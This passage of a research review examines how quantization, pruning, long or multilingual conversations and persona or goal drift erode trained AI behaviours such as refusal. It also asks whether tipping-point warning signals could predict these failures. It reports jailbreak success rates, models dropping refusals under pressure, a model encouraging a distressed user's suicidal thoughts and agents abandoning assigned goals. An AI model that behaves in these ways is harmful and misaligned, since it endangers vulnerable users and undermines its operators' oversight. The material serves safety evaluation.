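All three models collapsed between Q3_K_M and Q2_K. Above that point, the curves rise and fall. The larger model's dip at Q4_K_M may be noise, since it was not significant after Prejzner removed duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. The smaller model's publisher supplied the files for its top four levels, but Prejzner made the bottom two by rounding the 8-bit file again, so rounding errors accumulated differently in those two.

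Because of a scoring fault, the collapse was first reported in the wrong place. The first version of the test failed any model that rounded a number partway through a calculation, even if its method was correct, and the drop appeared to come between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner changed the questions so that rounding no longer mattered, the drop came one level lower.

Inside a model, the change can be much smoother. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) found that features, which are patterns in a model's activations that researchers can often interpret, weakened steadily as the number of bits fell. At 6 bits, 48.7% of the features in a Gemma model had degraded, but none met the paper's stricter standard for damage. Zhou and colleagues found that factual recall also declined gradually down to 4 bits, where the correct answer usually remained among the model's top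 five choices. At 2 bits, the correct answer typically ranked in the thousands and accuracy was zero. The failures at 4 bits and 2 bits are therefore different in kind, and the drop between them is not a single gradual decline.

Kaya's scaled errors are closer to a proper dose because they keep the pattern of error fixed and change only its size, so every point belongs to the same curve. An operator could test a build at half, full and one and a half times its own error to see whether refusal is changing steadily or is close to a steep drop, though the result would apply only to that build.

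## Removing weights and layers

Pruning removes some weights altogether, whereas rounding changes almost all of them slightly. In some models, accuracy holds steady as more weights are removed and then drops suddenly, while other models get worse from the first cut. Researchers often describe the effect of pruning as the first pattern, a plateau followed by a cliff. They know much less about whether refusal and other trained dispositions follow that pattern.

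### Kinds of pruning

- *Scattered pruning*, also known as unstructured pruning, sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the model. The dose is the *sparsity*, the share of weights that are zero.
- *Structured pruning* removes whole units, such as neurons or channels. The dose is the share of the model removed.
- *Layer removal* deletes entire layers. The dose is the number of layers removed, or their share of the total.

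A compromise known as 2:4 pruning zeroes two weights in every group of four, a regular pattern that some hardware can process faster.

Scattered pruning methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of about 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with inputs of about 2 scores 0.2. Wanda would therefore remove the 0.5 weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would start with the 0.1 weight. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones.

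### Where the curves drop

In *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as they pruned it. They used SliceGPT, a structured pruning method, without retraining the model.

| Share removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | SliceGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
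| 30% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 14.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 19.5 |
| 60% | 3,676 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 32.0 |
| 70% | 52,423 | 57.2 | 15.9 | 60.0 |
| 80% | no valid score | 4,262 | 50.2 | 162.7 |

All three scattered methods have a plateau and then a steep rise, but the rise comes much earlier with magnitude pruning. Where the rise begins therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, so it makes late damage look more sudden. With Wanda, the average error itself still rises sharply late on, by 0.2 between 10% and 50% sparsity and by 6.5 between 50% and 80%. With SliceGPT, it rises more steadily, by 1.2 and 2.1 over the same ranges.

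Ma and colleagues say models collapse at about 50% structured pruning, though they note that every cut does some damage. The figure fits some methods better than others. With SLEB, which removes whole layers, perplexity jumps from 30 to 106 between 40% and 50% pruning, but with SliceGPT it doesn't jump in that range. Retraining also raises the limit. With another structured method, it lowered perplexity at 50% pruning from 317 to 24.

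Image models can have cliffs at much higher sparsity. In *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (Liu, Praveen and Sheng, 2026), the accuracy of VGG16, an older image classifier, collapsed at about 98% sparsity under scattered pruning and about 90% under structured pruning. A vision transformer, whose design is closer to a language model's, collapsed at about 60% under structured pruning, though a closer comparison in the same paper found the cliff between 64% and 71%. The choice of axis matters here too, because going from 90% to 98% sparsity looks like a small step but removes four-fifths of the remaining weights.

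Liu and colleagues locate the start of a collapse by looking for a bend in the curve. If A is accuracy in percent, the collapse begins at the first sparsity level where

A(next level) − 2 × A(this level) + A(previous level) < −0.5

Readings of 93.0, 92.8 and 90.0 give −2.6, so the rule would mark the middle one. But the rule needs the reading after the bend, so it detects the bend too late to serve as an early warning.

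### One model, several cliffs

The position and width of the drop also depend on the task. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Both models had learned from the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. These are the scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama version under SparseGPT:

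| Sparsity | Competition maths | Logic | Timetable puzzles | Recalled facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.9 |

Interpolating between the tests gives a transition width of about 9 percentage points of sparsity for the timetable puzzles, 18 for maths and 36 for recalled facts. So the same cuts removed the ability to solve the puzzles abruptly and the ability to recall facts gradually. At 50% sparsity, an operator who tested the model only on the puzzles would have seen almost no damage, even though it had lost more than half of its maths score.

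Zhang and colleagues observe that scores collapse earlier on harder tests. All-or-nothing scoring may be part of the reason, since one wrong step can make a long maths answer wrong. They also conclude that pruning harms memorized knowledge more than reasoning. The Llama results support this, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 9.4 on recalled facts before pruning and 9.3 at 50% sparsity.

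Past the cliff, the models could no longer produce a sensible reply. At 70% sparsity, the Qwen model repeated the same few sentences until it reached the length limit, and at 80% it repeated a single sentence. On the timetable puzzles, both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because many replies contained no answer.

Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays nearly flat. *As easy as PIE* (2025), which tested older and smaller language models, found that pruning 20% to 50% of the weights usually had little effect on average accuracy but lowered it much more on the test items where the pruned and original models disagreed. The larger drop is partly a result of selecting items by that disagreement.

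### Why some layers matter more than others

Layer removal also tends to produce a plateau and a cliff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, tried to explain the cliff by following how an answer forms inside the model. They used multiple-choice questions and read the model's scores for the options after each layer, much as the routing study did for refusal. Their measure is

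decision margin at a layer = average of (score of the correct option − highest score of a wrong option)

The margin is negative when, on average, a wrong option is ahead. It stays negative through the early layers, then rises sharply above zero at what the paper calls the *transition point*. This is layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 30 of 36 in a small Qwen3 model. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama 3, the same option is ahead in the readings for almost every question.

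On their account, layers after the transition point mostly strengthen an answer that has already formed, so removing one shrinks the correct option's lead but doesn't eliminate it. Earlier layers prepare the information the answer forms from, and if too many are missing, the model runs out of layers before the correct option gets ahead. The internal states of a half-sized Llama 3 fit this account. Averaged over the whole text, the states at its last layer most resembled those at layer 24 of the original model, but at the position where it had to answer, they most resembled those at layer 9.

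In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues repeatedly removed the layer that changed the model's internal state least. In Llama 3, they removed eleven layers, all numbered 18 or higher, before removing layer 17. They class the resulting model, which had lost twelve layers (37.5%), as collapsed. The collapse could be due to how many layers were removed as well as which ones. The final margin had been shrinking throughout, as the margin account would predict.

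A second experiment separates the two explanations better, because it removes only one or two layers from the full Llama 3 model:

| Layers removed | Average of seven tests | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| 17 | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| 18 | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| 19 | 75.9% | 82.7% |
| 16 and 17 | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 17 and 18 | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| 18 and 19 | 66.6% | 65.7% |

The table supports a bottleneck around layer 17, a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the whole stretch before the transition is fragile. Layer 16 also comes before the transition point, but removing it did hardly more damage than removing layer 19. Even the bottleneck doesn't appear on three of the seven tests, where removing layer 17 did no more harm than removing layer 19.

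The Qwen3 results also count against the broader claim. The fourth layer removed from Qwen3 was layer 2, far before the model's transition point, yet Shi and colleagues list the resulting model among those that had not collapsed.

The layer of the transition point has a reported correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers a model can lose before it collapses. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the data come from several tasks on only three models, two of which have nearly the same transition point. If the correlation held up, an operator could estimate how many layers are safe to remove before removing any.

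Retraining partly restored the decision in Llama 3 with 37.5% of its layers removed, but not with one more layer removed (40.6%). All of these results concern multiple-choice answers. The refusal margin in the routing study also became positive only in the late layers, but neither study shows whether refusal depends on the same layers.

### Whether dispositions follow the same curve

There is little evidence on dispositions, and the studies of refusal do not plot refusal alongside accuracy over a range of sparsities. The available results suggest that refusal and truthfulness mostly weaken along with general ability, while bias can change earlier.

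Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned a Llama 2 chat model to 50% sparsity. On 100 harmful requests, the attack success rate was 16% before pruning, 17% after Wanda and 60% after magnitude pruning. In experiments by Ma and colleagues at the same sparsity, perplexity was 6.3 with Wanda and 14.9 with magnitude pruning. The method that did more damage to text prediction therefore also did more damage to refusal, although the comparison is indirect because it combines two studies.

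Testing a pruned model only with plain requests can miss part of the loss of refusal behaviour. After a Llama 3 model was pruned with Wanda using general sample text, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 4% on plain requests and from 1% to 13% on jailbreak prompts.

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tested two levels of a structured method that chooses what to remove according to the input. They compared each pruned model's decisions on jailbreak-style prompts with those of the original:

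| Share removed | Llama 2, same decision | Llama 2, wrongly answered | Qwen 2.5, same decision | Qwen 2.5, wrongly answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 70.2% | 29.0% | 89.1% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 62.4% | 31.3% | 82.0% | 16.9% |

Neither model has a plateau, and nearly all of the rise in Llama's wrong answers comes with the first cut. The paper's text gives somewhat worse figures for Llama at 30%. The study reports no ability score for comparison, and structured pruning also worsens text prediction from the first cut, so these results don't establish that refusal fails before ability does. As with Kaya's rounded models, a gradual loss on jailbreak prompts doesn't rule out an abrupt loss on plain requests.

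The same experiment shows how a model's safety can appear to recover as pruning continues. The toxicity score of Llama's replies peaked with 20% removed and then fell. Patel and colleagues suspect that heavier pruning made the text flatter and less coherent, and that the scoring tool rated such text as less toxic.

Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's weights, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) note in *Addition by Subtraction*, so overall sparsity is a poor guide to how much refusal remains. The pattern of removal also matters. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports that 2:4 pruning harms trustworthiness more than the looser 4:8 pattern, and that both harm it more than scattered pruning. Ma and colleagues found the same order for perplexity when pruning with Wanda, although all three versions had 50% of their weights removed.

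The closest measurement to one of truthfulness is in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well a Llama 3.1 model's activations separate true statements from false ones. When the model was pruned with Wanda, the separation was similar from 20% to 50% sparsity and much weaker at 65%. This resembles Wanda's perplexity curve for Llama 2, which turns upwards after 50%. However, a model whose activations separate true statements from false ones can still say something false.

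Bias gives the best evidence that a disposition can change before ability does. Earlier audits disagreed about even the direction of change. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, cite a 2022 study in which pruning could reduce toxic and stereotyped output, and later ones in which it widened gaps between demographic groups. In their own experiments, they asked questions such as which of two people is likely to fail a driving test, where the correct answer is "not stated". The table gives the share of correct answers, beside scores on the general knowledge exam MMLU, at 25% sparsity:

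| Pruning method | Qwen 2.5, "not stated" | Qwen 2.5, knowledge | Llama 3.1, "not stated" | Llama 3.1, knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% | 68.7% | 30.1% | 63.2% |
| Magnitude | 51.4% | 65.3% | 17.9% | 62.5% |
| Wanda | 61.5% | 67.2% | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| SparseGPT | 70.6% | 67.4% | 35.6% | 59.1% |

Magnitude pruning lowered Qwen's score on the bias questions by 22 points and its score on the knowledge exam by only about three. In Llama, Wanda improved the bias score but lowered the exam score by nearly seven points. The results were different on a second bias test, where Qwen's score fell by less than a point under magnitude pruning and Llama's fell by eight points under Wanda. An operator who ran only one of the two bias tests could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

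## Long conversations and unfamiliar inputs

The text a model receives can also make it stop behaving as trained, even when nobody has changed its weights or compressed its cache. This can happen when a conversation gets longer or a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first talks of suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published no data with the statement, either for single conversations or on average, so it is unclear whether the safeguards weaken a little with each message or hold until they suddenly fail.

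### How sudden lapses make a smooth average

Suppose every turn carries a 2% chance of a lasting lapse, after which the model answers every harmful request for the rest of the conversation. The share of conversations still intact after t turns is

share intact = 0.98ᵗ

The average refusal rate is about 36% after 50 turns. It declines smoothly, with a transition width of about 109 turns, even though the model stopped refusing at a single turn in each conversation.

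A model that weakens gradually in every conversation could produce the same average. Suppose its chance of refusing at turn t is 0.98ᵗ, whatever it did earlier in the conversation. Its refusal rate at each turn is identical to the first model's, but its first failures come much sooner:

| Turn | Refusal rate, both models | No failure yet, lasting lapses | No failure yet, gradual weakening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
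| 5 | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 33% |
| 20 | 67% | 67% | 1% |
| 50 | 36% | 36% | 0% |

Half of the conversations have failed by turn 35 when lapses are lasting, and by turn 8 when the behaviour weakens gradually. To tell the two patterns apart, a researcher needs to know the turn at which each conversation first failed. Scoring later turns also helps, because a gradually weakening model will still refuse some requests after its first failure.

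Some conversations end before anything goes wrong, and survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, allows for this. For each turn, it takes the conversations still running without a failure, calculates the share that get through that turn, and multiplies these shares together. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 5, another 40 end harmlessly at turn 6, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail at turn 10. The estimated chance of getting past turn 10 is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting 20 failures in 100 conversations would give 80%, which is too high because it treats the 40 short conversations as if they would all have got past turn 10. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents, with a limit of 20 steps per run.

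### When the first failure comes

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, recorded the first failure in each conversation, but for factual answers instead of refusals. Nine models answered academic questions correctly and then received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change each answer. In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average between the fifth and sixth follow-up. Li and colleagues conclude that the risk per turn grows as the pressure continues. However, the follow-ups used different tactics, such as emotional appeals and claims of expertise, which may explain the change in risk. The analysis also stops at the first wrong answer, so it cannot show whether the lapse lasted.

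In medical conversations, models that began with a safe reply and later gave an unsafe one usually did so at the first follow-up. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious condition says they intend to treat themselves and keeps asking for medication advice. They ran each conversation with eight models and labelled every reply. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 (54%) turned unsafe at the first follow-up. Of the other 1,350, 224 (17%) turned unsafe at the second.

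This fall in risk could have happened without any conversation becoming safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a 4% risk of failing at each turn and the other half never fail. The average risk per turn among surviving conversations starts at 2% and falls to about 0.5% after 50 turns, because most of the fragile conversations have already failed.

Jamil and Schmitt's averages are also misleading because a plot of them would look like a partial recovery. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0% at the first follow-up, then fell to 53.1% at the second. But the cumulative share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, which cannot fall, reached 71.6%. Some lapses were temporary. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at the first follow-up, 495 had a safe one at the second.

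Salmani and Lewis (2026) report only averages in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, but their conversations were much longer. They tested three open models, with a second copy of each playing a user who persistently sought a harmful answer. Across the models and two starting prompts, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies.

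The decline slowed sharply. In one case the rate of safe replies fell from 90% to 46% over the first six replies. If the risk of failure had stayed at that level, almost no replies would have been safe by the 51st, but 28% still were. The conversations most prone to failure may have failed early, or recoveries may have offset some of the new failures. Knowing when each conversation first failed would help to separate these explanations. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone causes the decline, since the simulated user was also applying pressure throughout.

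Models differ widely in whether a refusal lasts. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) counted the runs in which an agent using software tools first refused a harmful request and later carried it out. The share was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. These figures do not show at what point in a run the agent stopped refusing.

OpenAI has also reported progress since its 2025 statement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company says an updated model is over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. This figure is again an average. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time.

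### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models can perform worse in conversation even when the user applies no pressure. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

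Each model attempted each task ten times, so the results show how much its scores varied as well as their average. *Aptitude* is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and *unreliability* is the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The same model could therefore do nearly as well as before in one conversation and very badly in another on the same task. These results are evidence about single conversations, but they compare final scores and don't show the turn at which each conversation went wrong.

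In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested two models. Performance was already much less reliable with two pieces, and adding more pieces had little further effect. Plotted against the number of turns, reliability would drop early and then level off.

The cause is in dispute. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. The small fall in aptitude fits that argument, but a wrong guess about the user's intention could also make a model unreliable, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

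### Drift from the assistant persona

Developers train a language model to act as a helpful assistant, but it can also play many other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from its usual role using its internal activations. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 characters, such as a bard or a ghost, and subtracted the average from the activations of the same models answering normally. This gave a direction in activation space, and a model's position along it shows how closely the model resembles its usual assistant role.

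They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. On average, the models stayed close to the assistant role when helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The drift curves average over conversations. Their later points include only the conversations that lasted that long, so part of the slope could come from a change in which conversations remain.

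The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The drift therefore did not simply build up with each turn. A model can drift steadily because the user's messages become steadily more personal or demanding.

Lu and colleagues also traced a few individual conversations. In one, a Llama model's position drifted slowly as a simulated user in distress grew attached to it, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The slow internal change before a serious failure resembles a shrinking margin. But these are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often failures develop this way.

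In real coding sessions, the change came early. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions and tested models on copies of each session taken at different points. They asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

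On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like style, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text of one session of 1,242 user turns than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Ding and colleagues followed each session through several checkpoints, which gives better evidence about timing than an average over different conversations. The results suggest that the number of turns is a poor predictor of this kind of drift.

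The size of the shift is uncertain, and ratings from five judge models differed even on whether the average change was towards or away from the assistant style. The change was also mostly in tone, such as answering "Python" instead of denying any preference, so it is not evidence that long coding sessions weaken refusals.

### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent can also lose track of the goal it was given. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a stock-trading simulation from *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues. In the main test, the agent's standing instruction was to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation pressed it to favour low emissions instead. They measured drift at each step as

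drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money

The drift score is 0 if all the money goes toward the goal and 1 if none does. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models barely did.

Several of the newer models drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see its earlier decisions. The drift was worse when the history of bad decisions was longer. In a version where the agent had to change goals, two models reliably recovered within ten steps after GPT-4o-mini had spent 16 steps on the first goal, but only GPT-5.1 did so after 32.

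The main curves are averages of ten runs, and Menon and colleagues note that individual runs differed greatly. An average drift of 0.3 could mean that every run put 30% of its money in the wrong stocks, or that three runs in ten abandoned the goal completely. In one experiment, the researchers classified single runs. The models maximized profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the standing instruction to make low emissions the goal. Almost every run followed either the old goal or the new one perfectly. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while the standard versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit.

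### Harmful requests in less common languages

A change of language can weaken refusal in the first message. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, as a rough guide to how much of each language the models saw in training.

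| Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1% | English, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Khmer | 43.9% |

The models still answered most harmless requests in the rarest languages, refusing only 9.8% of them, so they had not lost the ability to respond.

Aziz and colleagues asked whether the models failed to recognize harm in these languages or recognized it without refusing. Using the ten most common languages, they found a direction in the models' activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. The direction also separated the two kinds of request well in most of the rarer languages, including some in which the models rarely refused.

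But harmful requests scored lower along this direction in the rarest languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. This resembles the downward shift in margins that can make a compressed model comply. Adding more of the direction to a model's activations restored refusal in many cases, and the rarer languages needed a larger addition.

The paper's title goes further than its evidence. A lower score could count as a weaker representation of harm, and in Qwen, about two-thirds of the failures that remained after the repair were requests the model answered even though the researchers' classifier had flagged them and the researchers had added the direction. There is good evidence for the paper's more cautious conclusion, that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

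The results can't show whether refusal declines gradually or abruptly as a language becomes rarer, because they are averages for three groups of languages, and languages within a group differ a lot. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 41.4% in Sinhala, both in the rarest group. Plotting scores for individual requests against whether the model refused would show more than dividing the languages into finer groups.

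### What a new conversation resets

When fine-tuning or pruning causes a loss of trained behaviour, the loss persists in every later conversation because the weights have changed. A loss that builds up during a conversation depends on the accumulated text, so a new conversation without that text starts with the original behaviour.

In Laban and Hayashi's results, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received instructions in pieces. Restating all the pieces in a final message raised the score to 76.6, but giving the model the same pieces at the start of a new conversation raised it to 90.9. The earlier exchange therefore lowered the score by about 14 points even after the model had all the information it needed.

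Refusal can also be slow to return within a conversation. Lu and colleagues used a jailbreak to make a Qwen model play a broker who helps with insider trading, then asked it a series of ordinary questions. The model's activations returned to the normal assistant range, but it refused the next harmful request in only half of the repeated trials. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the simulated user's messages became milder while the model's replies kept becoming less safe. Both results suggest hysteresis within a conversation, though the simulated user could still have been pursuing the same harmful aim indirectly through the milder messages.

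A reset works only if it removes the old text. Coding tools often summarize a long session to save space, but Ding and colleagues found that this barely affected the change in style, with an average difference of 0.03 points across 169 summaries. Menon and colleagues found that their agents picked up drift from another model's transcript, so an operator who replaces a drifting agent but passes on its history may pass on the drift too. Starting a new conversation also doesn't help when a user writes in Amharic, because the input is unfamiliar from the first message.

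## Which signals move before behaviour fails

Early warning of an abrupt loss requires a signal that changes while the model still refuses. Critical slowing down, the best-known candidate from ecology and climate science, has a simple mathematical basis, but only part of it applies to language models. Researchers have mostly tested other signals in these models.

### Why a system near a tipping point recovers slowly

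*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews signs that may appear before sudden shifts in ecosystems, climates and brains. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. Near certain kinds of tipping point, the pull back towards that state weakens towards zero, so each return takes longer.

The simplest model of this is a system that random shocks keep disturbing:

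x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

Here x is the distance from the usual state, and the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The noise is independent of the current state, so the variances add:

variance of x(t+1) = a² × variance of x(t) + s²

Once the fluctuations have settled down, the variance is the same at every step. Calling it V gives V = a²V + s², and therefore

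V = s² / (1 − a²)

The correlation between one reading and the next, known as the autocorrelation, is a itself.

| a | Variance when s = 1 | Steps for half of a disturbance to fade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

The shocks are equally large in all three rows. The variance grows because old shocks have not faded when new ones arrive.

Some real systems show warning signs before they change abruptly. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in which autocorrelation rose before each one, and a recording of a patient's brain activity in which variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure.

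The variance also becomes harder to estimate as the system slows, because successive readings contain much of the same information. For estimating variance, 100 readings are equivalent to about 60 independent ones when a is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and only 1 when it is 0.99.

### When the sign is missing or misleading

A large shock or a fast, permanent change in conditions can push a system into a new state without any slowing down beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues list both as reasons for missed warnings. Warnings can also be absent when a system approaches collapse gradually. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes fairly simple ecological models that collapse with no change in the usual indicators. A system with several variables slows down along one combination of them, so someone measuring a different combination may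 not detect the slowing.

False alarms are as much of a problem. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports that whole classes of systems always show the warning signals even though they have no tipping point.

The way researchers choose their cases can make the signals look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards a tipping point, but 266 populations died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, because a population that dies out by chance has to move away from its usual size quickly and in one direction. Someone who studied only the collapsed populations would have wrongly concluded that the signals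 had detected an approaching tipping point.

Another researcher suggested using this pattern to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings's reply, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found the same pattern before any unusually large fluctuation, even in a system with only one stable state. Researchers can avoid the selection problem by repeating an experiment and analysing every run, which is difficult with a climate but feasible with a small language model.

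*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested slowing down as a warning of honeybee colony collapse, in simulations and in real hives. The simulations suggested that collapse should come with slowing down, but that detecting it takes longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. The expected trends did appear in temperature records from real hives, but they poorly separated colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature separated them slightly better, though still not well.

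Whether warning signals work also depends on how fast conditions change. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, simulated a system approaching a tipping point at different speeds. Signals from a time series worked only if the system responded at least ten times faster than conditions changed, and a badly chosen averaging window could raise the required ratio to a hundred.

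Clarke and colleagues also compared many parts of the system at a single moment, which requires no time series. This method was still somewhat useful when the system responded about as slowly as conditions changed, but it failed when the parts were so strongly linked that they all fluctuated together.

### What carries over to a language model

The theory assumes that something pulls the system back after a disturbance. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't obviously do this for refusal. For example, training only on maths problems has no particular tendency to restore refusal margins that have slipped a little. However, in some of Wang and colleagues' runs, refusal fell and then largely returned, which suggests that a pull exists in some cases. The margin account doesn't require any slowing before an abrupt loss, which happens when steadily falling margins pass zero.

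Reinforcement learning fits the theory more closely. If the model gets slightly worse at its task, training on the reward corrects it, and this correction could weaken before a collapse.

Both kinds of training produce a time series, but it may be too short. In Qi and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning run, most of the loss of trained behaviour happened in about four steps. By the ten-to-one rule, the signal would work only if the model recovered from disturbances in less than half a step, which no one can measure.

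Converting a model to 4 bits is a fast, permanent change. It happens in a single step, so there is no time series that could give warning. To find out how close the converted copy is to failing, an operator has to vary the size of the rounding error deliberately, as Kaya did by applying half and twice the original error.

Scheffer and colleagues describe another kind of test, which is to apply a small disturbance and measure how fast the system recovers. They consider regular tests of this kind impractical or impossible for most natural systems, but a language model is easy to copy and disturb. The equivalent is to disturb each version slightly and count the lost refusals. Take the earlier bunched model, with a margin spread of 0.25, and suppose the test adds noise of scale 1 to each margin:

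| Mean margin | Harmful requests answered | Answered with added noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 31% |

In this calculation, when the mean margin has fallen to 1, the undisturbed model still refuses nearly every request, but the noisy one answers a sixth of them. With real weights, a single random change can push many margins the same way, so the test would need several noisy copies of each version.

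Comparing many prompts at a single checkpoint resembles the snapshot method, but the responses all depend on the same weights, so they are probably too strongly correlated for the variance across them to be informative. Separate training runs would be more independent but would cost much more.

### Alarms before a repetition loop

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves within a single reply until they reach the length limit. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREWARN, a procedure for testing whether a monitor raises its alarm before such a loop begins.

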